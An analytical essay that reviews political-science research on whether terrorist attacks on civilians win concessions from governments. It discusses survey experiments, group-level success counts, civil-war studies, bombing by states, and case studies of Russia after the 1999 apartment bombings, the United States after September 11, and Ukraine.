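When asked directly, people were very distrustful of terrorists. In the second study, 417 participants read a short paragraph on hostage-taking. Some also read that recent research had found that concessions make a safe release more likely, that they encourage future abductions, or both. All participants then rated the no-concessions policy, how likely the terrorists were to free the hostages after getting what they wanted, and how likely they were to use their gains for further attacks.

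| What participants read about concessions | Support for never conceding | Expect safe release | Expect further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.50 | 3.17 | 6.05 |
| They help to free hostages | 4.46 | 4.06 | 5.59 |
| They encourage abductions | 5.46 | 3.14 | 5.99 |
| Both | 4.80 | 3.87 | 5.72 |

All ratings run from 1 to 7. Without extra information, people thought a safe release rather unlikely even after a concession, and further attacks very likely. Warning them about future abductions changed almost nothing, presumably because they already expected more. Telling them about safe releases cut support for the policy of refusing concessions by a full point. Many people therefore seem to oppose a deal partly because they think it wouldn't work, and they will partly revise that belief. However, Mertes and colleagues found that people also rated the information about safe releases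 as less credible.

The third study suggests that the belief explains only part of the opposition. Its 829 participants read about kidnappers who wanted a million dollars for a journalist and had a reputation for keeping agreements. Some learned that the group would probably spend the money on more attacks, and others that it would probably spend it on supporting its own communities. The peaceful use lowered the expectation of further attacks by 1.83 points, but it reduced support for never conceding by only 0.53 points and raised the rating of how appropriate it would be to pay this ransom by only 0.70.

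The petition's wording also mattered a good deal. Some participants could sign a petition for paying the ransom, others a petition against it, and the researchers counted a refusal to sign the second as support for paying. Being offered the petition against paying multiplied the odds of being counted as a supporter by about four, apparently because people were reluctant to sign anything. The peaceful use of the money only doubled those odds. None of the three studies varied whether the kidnappers had already hurt someone, so we can't tell from them how much of the distrust comes from violence.

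*The Domestic Politics of Coercive Terrorism* (Gottfried 2013), a conference paper, reports experiments on national samples in Lebanon and the United States. Participants read about a terrorist attack in their own country by a group that demanded the release of one of its leaders and threatened more attacks. Gottfried varied whether the government gave in, whether the attacks continued and how the opposition in parliament reacted. Giving in cut approval of the country's leader by over 40 percent, while continued attacks cut it by just over 10 percent. Praise from the opposition raised approval by 10 percent in Lebanon and 4 percent in the United States. It helped most when the leader had made a concession, but conceding was still less popular than refusing.

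A leader who cared only about approval would refuse in both countries, whatever the leader believed about the group. The voters' reasons are less clear. Gottfried lists four possible ones, and only one, that the public may think the group insatiable, is close to Abrahms's explanation. Every participant read about an attack before judging the leader, so the experiment can't show how they would have judged the same release without one. The Lebanese half of the experiment answers Young's worry about Americans on whether concessions are unpopular, but not on whether violence makes a group's aims look extreme.

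### Citizens and governments

American opinion on hostages also varies with factors unrelated to the hostage-takers. In two large national surveys, Gilbert and Prather found that Republicans were much less willing than Democrats to support concessions, and the gap widened when the proposal came from a president of the other party. Parents were more supportive of some recovery efforts than people without children. Even if a killing hardens opinion on average, some groups may respond quite differently.

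Officials may also reason differently from the public. Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that policy elites are more patient than ordinary citizens and better at thinking ahead from an opponent's point of view. These traits could make officials more alert to the danger of further demands, or better at noticing when an attacker would settle. The results were similar when the researchers reran their analysis on the participants who most resembled such elites, although those participants also had no real islands at stake.

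Governments concede more often than their declared policies suggest. In 2013 the G8 countries pledged not to pay ransoms to terrorist groups, but Mertes and colleagues note that Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards. The American ban is narrower than is often assumed. According to Gilbert and Prather, it technically covers only ransoms the government itself pays to designated foreign terrorist organisations, so it applies to a small fraction of kidnappings. They also note that most hostages go free after the target makes a concession.

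## Comparisons of campaigns that attacked civilians

Governments that secretly pay ransoms may also make concessions to longer campaigns of violence, and Pape thought they often did. He found that the target state made a significant policy change in the attackers' favour in six of the eleven suicide campaigns he scored for his 2003 article. By 2005 his count was seven of thirteen, according to E-International Relations.

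Abrahms reached a much lower figure mostly because he defined success more strictly. Pape counted Israel's partial withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories for Palestinian attackers, and the 1997 release of Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin from prison as a third. Abrahms replied that the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent in the same period, so the occupation was growing. Israel had also agreed to withdraw in talks with the Palestine Liberation Organization, a rival of Hamas, so it is hard to know how much the bombings contributed.

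Abrahms also objected that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted just three countries, and that six of the campaigns targeted Israel. He added that groups that mostly attacked soldiers won every victory in Pape's later sample. That is true only if one excludes the Palestinian victories, because Abrahms's own table lists Hamas and Islamic Jihad as groups that mainly attacked civilians.

### Twenty-eight groups

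Abrahms took his groups from the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations. He identified 42 policy objectives from standard descriptions of the groups and graded the outcome of each. Full or partial achievement counted as success, and no perceptible progress counted as failure. Anything in between was a "limited success", which counted as neither. He was also generous to the groups in crediting violence with every success, even where a peace process may have contributed, and in not marking a group down for provoking retaliation.

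The groups achieved three of their 42 objectives, or 7 percent. Hezbollah drove international peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli troops in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of coastal areas in northern and eastern Sri Lanka from 1990. Adding the four limited successes raises the rate to 17 percent. Abrahms compared this with the 34 percent success rate that the leading study found for economic sanctions.

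All three successes were among the eight territorial objectives. Abrahms reported that groups failed in all 22 cases where they wanted to destroy a society or its values, but his table lists 25 maximalist objectives. He left the other three, which were limited successes, out of this comparison but kept al-Qaida's limited success in the territorial comparison.

He thought the choice of target mattered more than the type of aim, since groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved nothing. Sorting his 42 objectives by both gives these success rates:

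| Type of aim | Group mainly attacked civilians | Group mainly attacked military or diplomatic targets |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Maximalist | 0 of 18 | 0 of 7 |
| Neither | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
| All | 0 of 28 | 3 of 14 |

Abrahms's theory is about groups that attack civilians in pursuit of limited aims and are not believed when they say their aims are limited. By his own definition of a limited aim, only three of the 28 objectives in the civilian column fit: al-Qaida's demand that American forces leave the Persian Gulf, which he graded a limited success, and the campaigns of ETA and the PKK for Basque and Kurdish states. Eighteen of the 28 were in fact maximalist, and a government can refuse such demands without any psychological bias.

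The successes are also too few to support a strong conclusion. Only two of the 28 groups had any, and both were among the nine that mainly attacked military targets. If the choice of target made no difference, this would still happen by chance about one time in ten.

The Tamil Tigers may also be in the wrong column. Talibova and Wayne cite them as a group that mainly attacked the general public, including on trains and in markets. On that reading, groups with limited aims succeeded in one of four cases when they mainly attacked civilians and in two of four when they didn't. In Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (2010), Abrahms admitted that a pub full of off-duty soldiers is an ambiguous target, but maintained that civilian and military targets can almost always be told apart in the leading databases. Even if they can, a group that attacks both kinds of target still has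 to be assigned to one column.

The choice of groups also skews the count. Every group on the State Department's list was still active in 2001, so a group that had won and laid down its weapons could not appear on it. Algeria's National Liberation Front, which bombed cafés in Algiers and took power when France left in 1962, is missing for this reason. Groups that governments crushed early are missing too, which biases the count the other way. The list also reflects American concerns. Seven of the 42 objectives are the destruction of Israel, so Israel's survival counts as seven separate failures.

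Abrahms later discussed some of the missing winners in *Terrorism Success Stories Revisited*, a chapter of his book *Rules for Rebels*. He argued that the Irgun in British Palestine, the African National Congress and Hezbollah all concentrated on military and other government targets. Talibova and Wayne agree about the Irgun. But its best-known attack, on the British headquarters in Jerusalem's King David Hotel in 1946, killed 91 people, many of them civilians, and it is unclear which kind of violence the British were responding to when they left.

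### Larger samples

In *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (2012), Abrahms repeated the comparison with 125 campaigns. According to the abstract on ExpertFile, campaigns against civilians were significantly less effective at winning concessions than guerrilla campaigns against military targets. His logit models estimated how each feature of a campaign changes its odds of success while holding the other measured features fixed. With this many campaigns, the result no longer depends on how one classifies the Tamil Tigers.

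Other researchers also find that few groups get what they demand. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a survey of this literature, cites three studies covering hundreds of groups, in which 7 to 13 percent achieved some or all of their stated objectives. It also reports that 43 percent of campaigns ended with the group joining the political process. A government that lets former bombers stand for election has evidently decided that it can tolerate them, whatever aims it once attributed to them.

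A low success rate for groups that attack civilians means little unless it is compared with the rate for similar groups that don't. *Do Terrorists Win?* (Fortna, 2015) makes this comparison among 104 rebel groups active in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. Fortna classified a group as terrorist only if it ran a systematic campaign of indiscriminate attacks on civilians in public places. This definition excludes groups that only killed particular people for helping the government, a practice so common in civil wars that including it would leave few nonterrorist groups for comparison.

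Fortna controlled for factors that might affect both a group's tactics and its success, and found that rebel groups that used terrorism were less likely than other rebel groups to achieve their larger political objectives. Their wars also lasted longer. Terrorism seemed to hurt rebels' chances less against democracies, but the groups that used it still did not win there.

This is better evidence of failure than the count of 28 groups, because every group in the sample was strong enough to fight a civil war. Fortna and Abrahms both expect the rebels to get nothing, but for different reasons. Fortna argues that attacking civilians is easier than attacking soldiers, so, in a passage Talibova and Wayne quote, "terrorism signals military impotence rather than strength". The government therefore refuses because it doubts the threat. Abrahms thinks the government believes the threat but refuses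 because it doubts the rebels' promise to stop.

Hostage-taking allows a closer comparison, because the demands are specific and the talks are short. Ben Solomon reports in *Does terrorism work* that, in a study by Abrahms and Matthew Gottfried, killing civilians or captives "significantly lowers the likelihood of bargaining success". Governments were also more willing to deal when hostage-takers wanted prisoners or money than when they made political demands. Abrahms's theory predicts the lower success after killings, as when a group kills ten of its thirty hostages. But hostage-takers often kill because a government has already refused their demands, and in those cases the killings did not cause the refusal.

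### Rebels who are offered talks

Some researchers who studied civil wars month by month reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, Thomas (2014) found that governments in African civil wars from 1989 to 2010 were more likely to negotiate with rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks, and offered them more concessions.

Thomas regards talks as a gain in themselves for rebel groups. Governments dislike granting them because talks give a group recognition and may encourage others to copy its methods. Of 106 African rebel groups, 36 had explicitly demanded negotiations. Talks also lead to other gains, with 64 percent of concessions coming in months when the two sides were negotiating.

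When rebels kill a local politician or a suspected informer, residents see that the state can't protect people who cooperate with it. Some begin cooperating with the rebels for their own safety, and the government may drive more people to the rebels by retaliating clumsily. As the government loses control of the population, it becomes less likely to win the war, and compromise becomes more attractive. This process doesn't require anyone to draw conclusions about the rebels' aims. Thomas thinks it works when rebels choose their victims, and that indiscriminate attacks can backfire.

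Thomas and Fortna disagree less than they seem to, because Thomas includes selective killings, which Fortna leaves out, and measures what governments offered in a given month, while Fortna measures how the war ended. Bombings could win a group several rounds of talks and a few prisoner releases but never the province it is fighting for. The monthly figures also leave it uncertain whether attacks caused the offers, since rebels who expect talks have a reason to attack beforehand to strengthen their bargaining position.

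Still, the African results are hard to reconcile with any strong version of Abrahms's argument. If attacks on civilians reliably convinced governments that no deal was possible, more attacks should not lead governments to open negotiations.

Reed Wood and Jacob Kathman found in *Too Much of a Bad Thing?* (2014) that a negotiated settlement became more likely as rebels killed more civilians, but less likely again at very high levels of killing.

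The earlier worked example can produce the same curve. There, conceding cost the government 40, continued attacks cost it H, and it believed with probability p that the attacker would take the concession and attack anyway. Its gain from conceding was H(1 − p) − 40. Suppose that more killing raises both H and p:

| Level of violence | H | p | Gain from conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 0.2 | 8 |
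| Moderate | 80 | 0.3 | 16 |
| Very high | 150 | 0.8 | −10 |

Moderate violence helps the rebels because it increases the government's fear of further harm more than its distrust. At very high levels of violence, distrust outweighs fear. The numbers are invented, and the curve could have other causes. For example, rebels who massacre villagers may lose the local support that made them worth negotiating with.

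### Concessions to a group's supporters

The studies discussed so far compare outcomes with the armed group's own demands. Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, argue that this is often the wrong comparison. An armed group needs money, shelter and silence from nonmembers, who usually want less than the group does.

Their model puts policy on a line. Suppose the government prefers a policy at 0, the supporters at 3 and the group at 10, and each loses the distance between the actual policy and the one they prefer. The supporters lose 3 if the government keeps its policy and 7 if the group takes power, so they don't want the group to win. They may still fund attacks if the group is unlikely to win and the government will move to, say, 2 to make them stop. They may even prefer a fanatical group, because its members need less encouragement to fight.

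In this model, the government can concede even when it is quite certain that the group is maximalist. It is bargaining with the group's supporters, and it only needs them to stop helping the group once they have something worth protecting. The group never reaches 10, so a researcher who checks only its stated demands records a failure.

Coe and colleagues examined Hamas and the Provisional IRA, which most scholars count as failures. They found that the target governments at times changed their policies in ways the groups' supporters wanted. Support for violence then fell, and the violence dropped sharply. Much as their model predicts, supporters believed that the attacks had forced the concessions and had to stop for the concessions to last. Two cases can't establish how common this is, and the basic model assumes that a group without supporters will not attack. Even so, these findings undermine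 Abrahms's practice of measuring success by a group's stated objectives.

### Do extreme groups choose different targets?

Talibova and Wayne examined 69,540 attacks by 600 groups between 1970 and 2015 and found that civilians were the target in 27 percent of attacks by maximalist groups, compared with 38 percent of attacks by groups with limited aims. After controlling for the group's size, age and ideology and for conditions in the country, they estimated that maximalists had about 33 percent higher odds of choosing a government target. These findings don't support a society's inference that a group attacking its civilians wants to destroy it.

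They had expected this, because a group that fights by attrition attacks the public to make it press the government to give way. Maximalists can't expect anyone to concede what they want, so they attack symbols of the state to provoke a crackdown, which brings them recruits and may one day make them strong enough to take power by force.

The worked example assumed that maximalists were four times as likely as limited attackers to attack civilians. But on the figures in this section, a government that puts p at 0.2 and then learns that the group's latest attack hit civilians rather than officials should lower p to about 0.15.

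The result may depend heavily on how separatists are classified. Talibova and Wayne class secession as a maximalist goal, because no government can be persuaded to give up half its territory. Abrahms classes it as limited. Separatists carried out 14,653 of the attacks, against 9,360 by all the groups with goals that Talibova and Wayne call limited. If separatists were moved to the limited category, they would account for most of its attacks. A few very active groups also dominate the data. The median group carried out five attacks, and the most active carried out 5,314.

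Maximal groups' attacks killed or wounded about one more person each, against an overall average of 6.4. But the model explains less than 1 percent of the variation in casualties between attacks, so a government can learn very little about a group's aims from the number of casualties. Because every group in the database had used terrorism, the comparison also can't show whether groups that attack civilians want more than groups that never do, which is closer to what a newly attacked government would want to know.

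### Bombing by states

Weak groups may fail simply because they are weak, but states with air forces have also tried to win concessions by hurting civilians. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Pape compared air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians to make their government give in, from denial, which destroys the forces the government needs to keep what the attacker wants. Pape found that punishment hardly ever worked, though denial sometimes did.

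In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter statistically analyzed cases of coercive bombing from 1917 to 1999. Coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military was more vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. So the weakness of attackers doesn't fully explain the poor record of attacks on civilians. Selection remains a problem, though. Alexander Downes argued in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) that states target civilians when a war becomes long and costly, and in such wars the enemy has already shown that it won't give in easily.

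Pape's distinction also suggests a simpler explanation for Abrahms's results. Guerrillas may do better than terrorists because they attack their opponent's ability to hold the disputed territory, regardless of what anyone infers about their aims. Hezbollah, for example, killed soldiers who were occupying the land it wanted them to leave. Each attack made the occupation harder to sustain in a way that bombing a market in a distant city would not have.

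Some of the best evidence on how bombed populations respond comes from Vietnam. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas, in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), used American records of who controlled each hamlet and found that bombing shifted control towards the communist insurgents. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín, in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), used something close to a natural experiment. The American military scored each hamlet's security with a formula and rounded the result, so hamlets just below a rounding threshold received more bombs than nearly identical hamlets just above it. In the more heavily bombed hamlets, the insurgents became more active and local government grew weaker.

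These villagers' response is evidence about whether people resist harder when attacked, but they were not deciding whether to grant a demand. Their response also doesn't show whether they thought the Americans wanted to destroy them.

Resistance can also collapse if the violence is heavy enough. *Repression Works (just not in moderation)* (Zhukov, 2022) uses monthly records from 14 districts of Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, covering government operations that ranged from arrests to shelling. Zhukov weighted the data because governments don't repress at random. In an average district, fewer than one rebel attack followed a month with no government operations, 18 followed a month with 100 operations, and fewer than one followed a month with 250.

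A second model, which allows a sudden break, put the threshold at 187 operations a month. Just below it, the model predicts 297 rebel attacks, which is not believable because no district ever saw more than 64 in a month. Very few months came near the threshold. The same general shape appears in data on 71 countries, where rebel violence rose and then fell as repression increased in 60 to 96 percent of them, depending on the dataset and the model.

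Zhukov assumes that civilians care about safety above all, so they help one side or stay neutral, whichever is least dangerous. Beyond the threshold, helping the rebels becomes so dangerous that the rebels can't replace their losses. Civilians only need to believe that they are safer if they stay away from the rebels, which is still a kind of assurance. They don't have to trust the government or think its aims are limited.

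For the rebels themselves, this is closer to brute force than to coercion, since they stop because they can no longer fight. Abrahms's argument allows for such cases, but they do contradict the idea that people always fight harder the more they suffer. The government also has to maintain its police state, because relaxing it invites the next challenger. Zhukov points out that rebellion returned to Chechnya in the 1990s despite two centuries of efforts to suppress it, including the deportation of much of the population.

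### Restraint and disavowal

Most armed groups could never approach such a threshold, and Abrahms advises them not to attack civilians. In *Rules for Rebels* (2018), he argued that capable leaders learn that such attacks are counterproductive and restrain their fighters. When fighters attack civilians anyway, leaders can limit the damage by denying the group's involvement or saying the attackers disobeyed orders.

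*Explaining Terrorism* (2015), by Max Abrahms and Philip Potter, found that groups in the Middle East and North Africa without centralised leadership were more likely to attack civilians. It also found that violence by groups in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan became less selective after drone strikes weakened their leadership. If many attacks on civilians happen because leaders fail to control their members, those attacks are poor evidence of what the leaders want.

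However, denials are easy to make, so a maximalist group can make one too. Governments have more reason to believe leaders who punish the fighters responsible, since a group bent on destroying its enemy would probably want to keep them. But admitting that fighters disobeyed brings back the problem in Kydd and Walter's model, because the government may accept that the leaders are sincere and still wonder whether they can make anyone observe a ceasefire. Leaders known for tight control have the opposite difficulty, since governments are unlikely to believe that the bombing happened without their approval.

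Weak leadership could also produce much of the statistical pattern by itself. In a hypothetical set of 200 groups, 100 are well led, and 30 percent of these win concessions whatever they attack. The other 100 are badly led, and only 5 percent of these do. Twenty of the well-led groups and 80 of the badly led ones mainly attack civilians. Ten of the 100 groups that mainly attack civilians would then win concessions, compared with 25 of the remaining 100. Attacking soldiers would appear to be two and a half times as effective, even though the choice of target had no effect on any group's chances. Researchers can correct for this if they can measure leadership quality, but that is hard to do from outside a secret organisation.

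### Failure and its causes

Fortna and Abrahms both find that attacks on civilians lower the chance of a concession, but even if they are right, this doesn't explain why governments refuse. In his exchange with Krause, Abrahms summed up the research as showing that terrorism reduces bargaining success "by strengthening politically intransigent hardliners". Voters might turn to hardliners because they think the attackers want to destroy the country, but they might equally be angry, or think that hardliners will protect them better. The results would also look the same whether governments refused because the rebels were too weak to be feared, as in Fortna's explanation, or because they misunderstood the rebels' aims and didn't believe their promises, as in Abrahms's.

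## What targets concluded in Russia, the United States and Ukraine

Abrahms also wrote case histories to find out what targets believed, including ones on Russia after the 1999 apartment bombings and on the United States after September 11, 2001. The war in Ukraine came later and has much better survey data. In each case, it helps to ask what the attacker said it wanted, what the public thought it wanted, whether that belief changed after the attack, and whether people became less willing to concede at the same time.

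### Russia before and after the apartment bombings

Chechnya declared independence in 1991, and Russian troops invaded in December 1994 to take it back. The Chechen leaders said they wanted their own state, which Abrahms counts as a limited aim, and the scholars he quotes say that ordinary Russians believed them. About 70 percent of Russians opposed the war. President Boris Yeltsin's approval rating rose from 21 to 52 percent in the three months after February 1996, as he called off military operations and sought talks. The Khasavyurt agreement of August 1996 gave Chechnya control of its own government and finances. Abrahms writes that it committed Russia to giving up Chechnya by December 2001, but the agreement only postponed a decision on its status until then.

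In September 1999, bombs in Moscow and Volgodonsk killed 229 people by Abrahms's count. The government blamed Chechens and soon sent the army back into Chechnya. Abrahms reports that only 15 percent of Russians afterwards thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. In a September 2000 poll, people were almost twice as likely to name motives such as "kill Russians" or "bring Russia to its knees." Russians had preferred an independent Chechnya to more fighting by two to one during the first war, but after the bombings they preferred fighting by about the same margin.

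The dates of the polls weaken what looks like a close match with Abrahms's theory. He cites no poll from before the bombings on what Russians thought the Chechens wanted, so he relies on scholars' descriptions for that earlier belief. The poll on motives was taken a year after the bombings, and the new war had been going on for most of that year. His evidence of distrust comes from November 2002, when Russians said that the Chechens could not be trusted to keep a land-for-peace deal, and January 2003, when the most common reason they gave was "because of the terrorist acts." But Chechen gunmen had taken a Moscow theatre audience hostage in October 2002, and many respondents were probably thinking of that. Even then, 71 percent liked the idea of trading land for peace.

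The first war also included an attack on civilians that had the opposite result. In June 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev seized more than a thousand hostages at a hospital in the Russian town of Budyonnovsk, and over a hundred people died. The Russian government agreed to a ceasefire and talks. Abrahms describes the first war as a guerrilla war based in Chechnya and acknowledges only in a footnote that Russian civilians had suffered terrorist attacks before 1999.

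### What else changed in 1999

Emil Pain, who had advised Yeltsin on relations between Russia's ethnic groups, agrees in *The Second Chechen War* (2000) that opinion reversed within months. In 1998, 82 percent of Russians were happy about Chechnya's separation or willing to accept it. But people who would accept separation didn't necessarily want it. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian People's Views on Chechnya* (1997), 47 percent hoped Chechnya would remain Russian, but only 13 percent would have sent troops to restore control.

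Pain gives several reasons for the reversal besides the bombings. Between the wars, armed groups from Chechnya raided neighbouring regions and kidnapped journalists and aid workers. In August 1999 Basayev led fighters into Dagestan, the Russian republic next door. Pain writes that the army's first victories there "completely reversed public opinion" by persuading people that force could work. NATO's bombing of Serbia that spring had already made many Russians feel that Western governments had no standing to object.

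The Dagestan incursion matters most for Abrahms's argument because it gave Russians direct evidence about aims. Hale (2000) recounts in *Is Russian Nationalism on the Rise?* that the invaders announced they would set up an Islamic government in Dagestan. Russians could have concluded from this announcement and the invasion itself, without inferring anything from the bombs, that some Chechen commanders wanted more than an independent Chechnya.

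Who planted the bombs remains disputed. Pain found no proof that the Chechen authorities were involved, and Chechnya's president, Aslan Maskhadov, sent his condolences. doc.surf's *1999 Russian apartment bombings* describes how police arrested agents of Russia's security service, the FSB, after another device was found in the city of Ryazan. Officials said the episode was a drill. In a 2015 survey by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, 65 percent of respondents had little or no idea who was behind the bombings. Only 4 percent thought the security services might have helped prepare the bombings and two later hostage-takings, which the survey grouped together.

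Abrahms replies that it doesn't matter who carried out the bombings, because the public believed the Chechens were guilty. That is reasonable for a theory about perceptions. But the Chechen government disowned the bombings and attached no demand to them, so they are an odd test of whether violence can win a concession. Russians therefore also learned who had attacked them, and why, largely from their own officials.

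Those officials had prepared for the task. According to Pain, the military decided after the first war that it had lost the contest for public opinion, and that the government had failed to present the Chechen fighters as criminals and terrorists. In the second war, the military restricted reporters' access, and a new government centre filtered news from the front. Koltsova (2000), in *Change in the Coverage of the Chechen Wars*, found that media coverage went from sharp criticism in 1995 to almost unanimous support in 1999. The government also raised its war aims in stages, from repelling the invaders of Dagestan to creating a buffer zone, then to destroying the terrorists, and by January 2000 to keeping Russia whole, which had also been an aim of the unpopular first war.

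Gerber and Mendelson (2002), in *How Russians Think about Chechnya*, found signs that the government's messaging worked. In their survey of 2,405 Russians in September and October 2001, almost two-thirds said the need to fight terrorism was very important to how they judged the war. People who saw the war as a matter of national security were more likely to want to step up the fighting, but some may have adopted the government's case because they already favoured the war.

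All these causes occurred within a few months of one another, and Abrahms's polls can't separate their effects. The bombings very probably contributed to the demand for war, but it is much less certain how much they did so by changing beliefs about Chechen aims.

### Distrust outlasted support for the war

Even when support for the war was at its height, many Russians would have accepted Chechen independence, a demand they supposedly no longer believed was sincere. Hale reports that over 70 percent wanted to continue the operation, but that in late December 1999, 59 percent of the war's supporters would have accepted an independent Chechnya. Forty-eight percent of Russians said they would back negotiations if Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, proposed them, and 42 percent said they would not. According to Goble (2007), in *Far Fewer Russians Now Back Moscow's 1999 Invasion of Chechnya*,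 a plurality already thought in 2000 that closing the border would have been enough.

Lambroschini (1999), in *Russia*, cites a poll in which 60 percent felt hatred for the Chechens and wanted revenge. But only 38 percent supported the war "whatever the price." A researcher at the polling agency VTsIOM told her that some educated Russians had begun to think that people would not blow up houses for nothing and must have been pushed to it. These Russians were attributing the attacks to the attackers' circumstances, which Abrahms expects targets not to do.

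VTsIOM, and later the Levada Center, repeatedly asked Russians whether to keep fighting in Chechnya or negotiate. The Jamestown Foundation reported the results in *Polls Show Support for Chechen Operation on Increase* (2001), *Russians Say Talk, Not More War* (2002), *Russian Opinion Turns Away from War* and *Support for Chechen War Erodes*. The first row below shows a similar question that Abrahms cites.

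| Date | Fight on (%) | Negotiate (%) | Recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000 | 73 | 19 | Apartment bombings, six months before |
| July 2001 | 36 | 53 | |
| Autumn 2001 | 41 | 44 | September 11 attacks |
| May 2002 | 31 | 62 | |
| December 2002 | 36 | 56 | Moscow theatre siege, two months before |
| July 2004 | 24 | 63 | Raid on the republic of Ingushetia, one month before |

Support for fighting fell by half in about eighteen months. It rose sharply after the theatre siege, but most of that increase had disappeared by December, and the Ingushetia raid produced no increase. Abrahms writes that support for Putin's Chechnya policy never dropped below 67 percent after 2000. People can approve of a president's handling of a war and still want talks, and these figures don't suggest that the public had given up on compromise.

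Russians' opinion of the Chechens did not recover in the same way. The Jamestown Foundation's *Poll Highlights Hostility toward Chechens* reports an October 2003 poll in which 67 percent were convinced that Chechens understood only force and took attempts to talk to them as equals for weakness. In *The Secession Question* (2001), the pollster Yury Levada explains that most Russians were willing to part with Chechnya because they found things as they stood "unbearable", and not out of any affection for its people.

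People can therefore become willing to make a deal again without changing what they have concluded about the enemy's character. Gerber and Mendelson's survey suggests why. Asked what feelings reports from Chechnya aroused, 68 percent of respondents chose alarm at the army's losses, while 15 percent chose anger at the Chechens. Those who felt alarm had 59 percent higher odds of favouring a ceasefire.

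The government refused to let Chechnya go anyway. It defeated the separatists and put a former rebel, Ramzan Kadyrov, in charge. *One Russian in Eight No Longer Views Chechnya as Part of Russia* (Goble, 2013) reports that the share of Russians who would use force to prevent secession had fallen from 27 percent in 2000 to 10 percent by 2013. RFE/RL reported from the same poll that half the country would have been glad or indifferent to see Chechnya leave. Hardening public opinion may have helped Putin start the war, but it can't explain why he never offered independence in the years when most voters would have accepted it.

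### The United States after September 11

Abrahms argues that al-Qaida's demands remained consistent after Osama bin Laden declared war on the United States in February 1998. Bin Laden wanted American forces out of Saudi Arabia and the rest of the Persian Gulf. He also wanted Washington to stop supporting wars that killed Muslims, stop propping up rulers such as the Saudi royal family, and end its alliance with Israel. He told American audiences more than once that it was a lie to say al-Qaida was attacking their values.

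In November 2001 President George W. Bush said that the September 11 attacks themselves had revealed "the true nature of these terrorists", which is nearly a definition of correspondent inference. The aims he ascribed to al-Qaida closely matched the damage. When Americans were afraid to fly, he said the terrorists wanted them to stop flying, and when the economy shrank, he said the terrorists had wanted it to stop. When a reporter asked him that October about the anthrax letters then arriving at American offices, Bush had no direct evidence of who had sent them, but he said that they too were meant to disrupt Americans' way of life. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American government laboratory.

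The anthrax remark is Abrahms's strongest evidence, because Bush could hardly have based it on anything except the effects of the letters. The rest is harder to interpret, because a president preparing a country for war has good reasons to describe the enemy as impossible to appease, whatever his advisers tell him in private.

In polls from the same weeks, the public broadly agreed with Bush. In one, a fifth of Americans accepted that unfair treatment of other countries might have motivated the attacks, and 70 percent rejected the idea. In another, 15 percent thought American foreign policy was partly the reason. In a third poll, more people said the terrorists had attacked because of America's democracy, freedom, values or way of life than because of its interference in the Muslim world.

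The first of these questions confuses two issues. An American who thought that al-Qaida was furious about the bases in Saudi Arabia, but that the bases were fair, would have had to answer no. All three polls date from late September 2001, so they can't show whether the attacks changed anyone's mind. Many Americans may have had no earlier belief to change. According to Abrahms, American leaders and journalists had said little about bin Laden's reasons after the bombings of 1996 and 1998, and major Western journalists began quoting al-Qaida's statements regularly only in 2004. If Americans hadn't heard al-Qaida's demands, they couldn't have disbelieved them, and al-Qaida had failed to get its message across, which is a simpler problem than the one Abrahms describes.

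This case also seems unlikely to meet his first condition, that the attacker must not have a maximalist aim. He classed only one of al-Qaida's four demands, the withdrawal from the Gulf, as limited. He declined to say whether granting the demands would have ended the violence or only moved it elsewhere. A November 2002 public letter to Americans, attributed to bin Laden, lists conversion to Islam as its first demand. Americans who thought al-Qaida wanted to transform their society were exaggerating a real part of its message.

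The United States would surely have refused most of these demands anyway. Abrahms calls it "inconceivable" that it would ever have complied fully, given its large strategic interests in the Middle East. In the earlier worked example, a government that would lose more by conceding than by enduring further attacks refuses even when p is zero. If giving up the Gulf would have hurt the United States more than further attacks, it would have refused whether or not it believed al-Qaida was sincere.

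Abrahms replies that the United States moved further from al-Qaida's demands. It increased its forces in the Gulf fifteenfold, drew closer to the Saudi and Pakistani governments, supported military operations that killed tens of thousands of Muslims, and became a less impartial mediator between Israel and the Palestinians. He doubts that Americans would have chosen policies that so systematically aggravated al-Qaida's grievances if they had thought those grievances were real.

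This makes the claim more interesting but harder to prove. A government could believe all of bin Laden's complaints and still invade Afghanistan, with Pakistan's necessary help, to destroy the group that had just killed almost 3,000 people. That would be brute force rather than bargaining. Most of the extra troops in the Gulf went to Iraq, and the Bush administration had other reasons for that war, although Abrahms is right that the public would have been less likely to support it without September 11.

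In 2003 the United States did part of what al-Qaida wanted by withdrawing most of its troops from Saudi Arabia. That spring the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told Vanity Fair that their presence had been a huge recruiting device for al-Qaida, so at least one senior official evidently understood the demand well. Abrahms points out that the number withdrawn was tiny compared with the 150,000 troops who had just arrived in the region.

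### Ukraine and the limits of what people will concede

Ukrainians had less need to infer the attacker's aims from the damage. In July 2021, seven months before the full-scale invasion, Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. When the invasion began, he said Russia did not plan to occupy Ukraine, but his army was advancing on Kyiv. In September 2022 he declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Russia has also made demands that sound limited, such as a neutral Ukraine outside NATO and recognition of the land Russia holds. A Ukrainian who believes Russia wants to end Ukraine as an independent country can point to Putin's words and the march on the capital. *A grim reality and a brighter future*, an analysis from the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes the confrontation as existential for Ukrainians.

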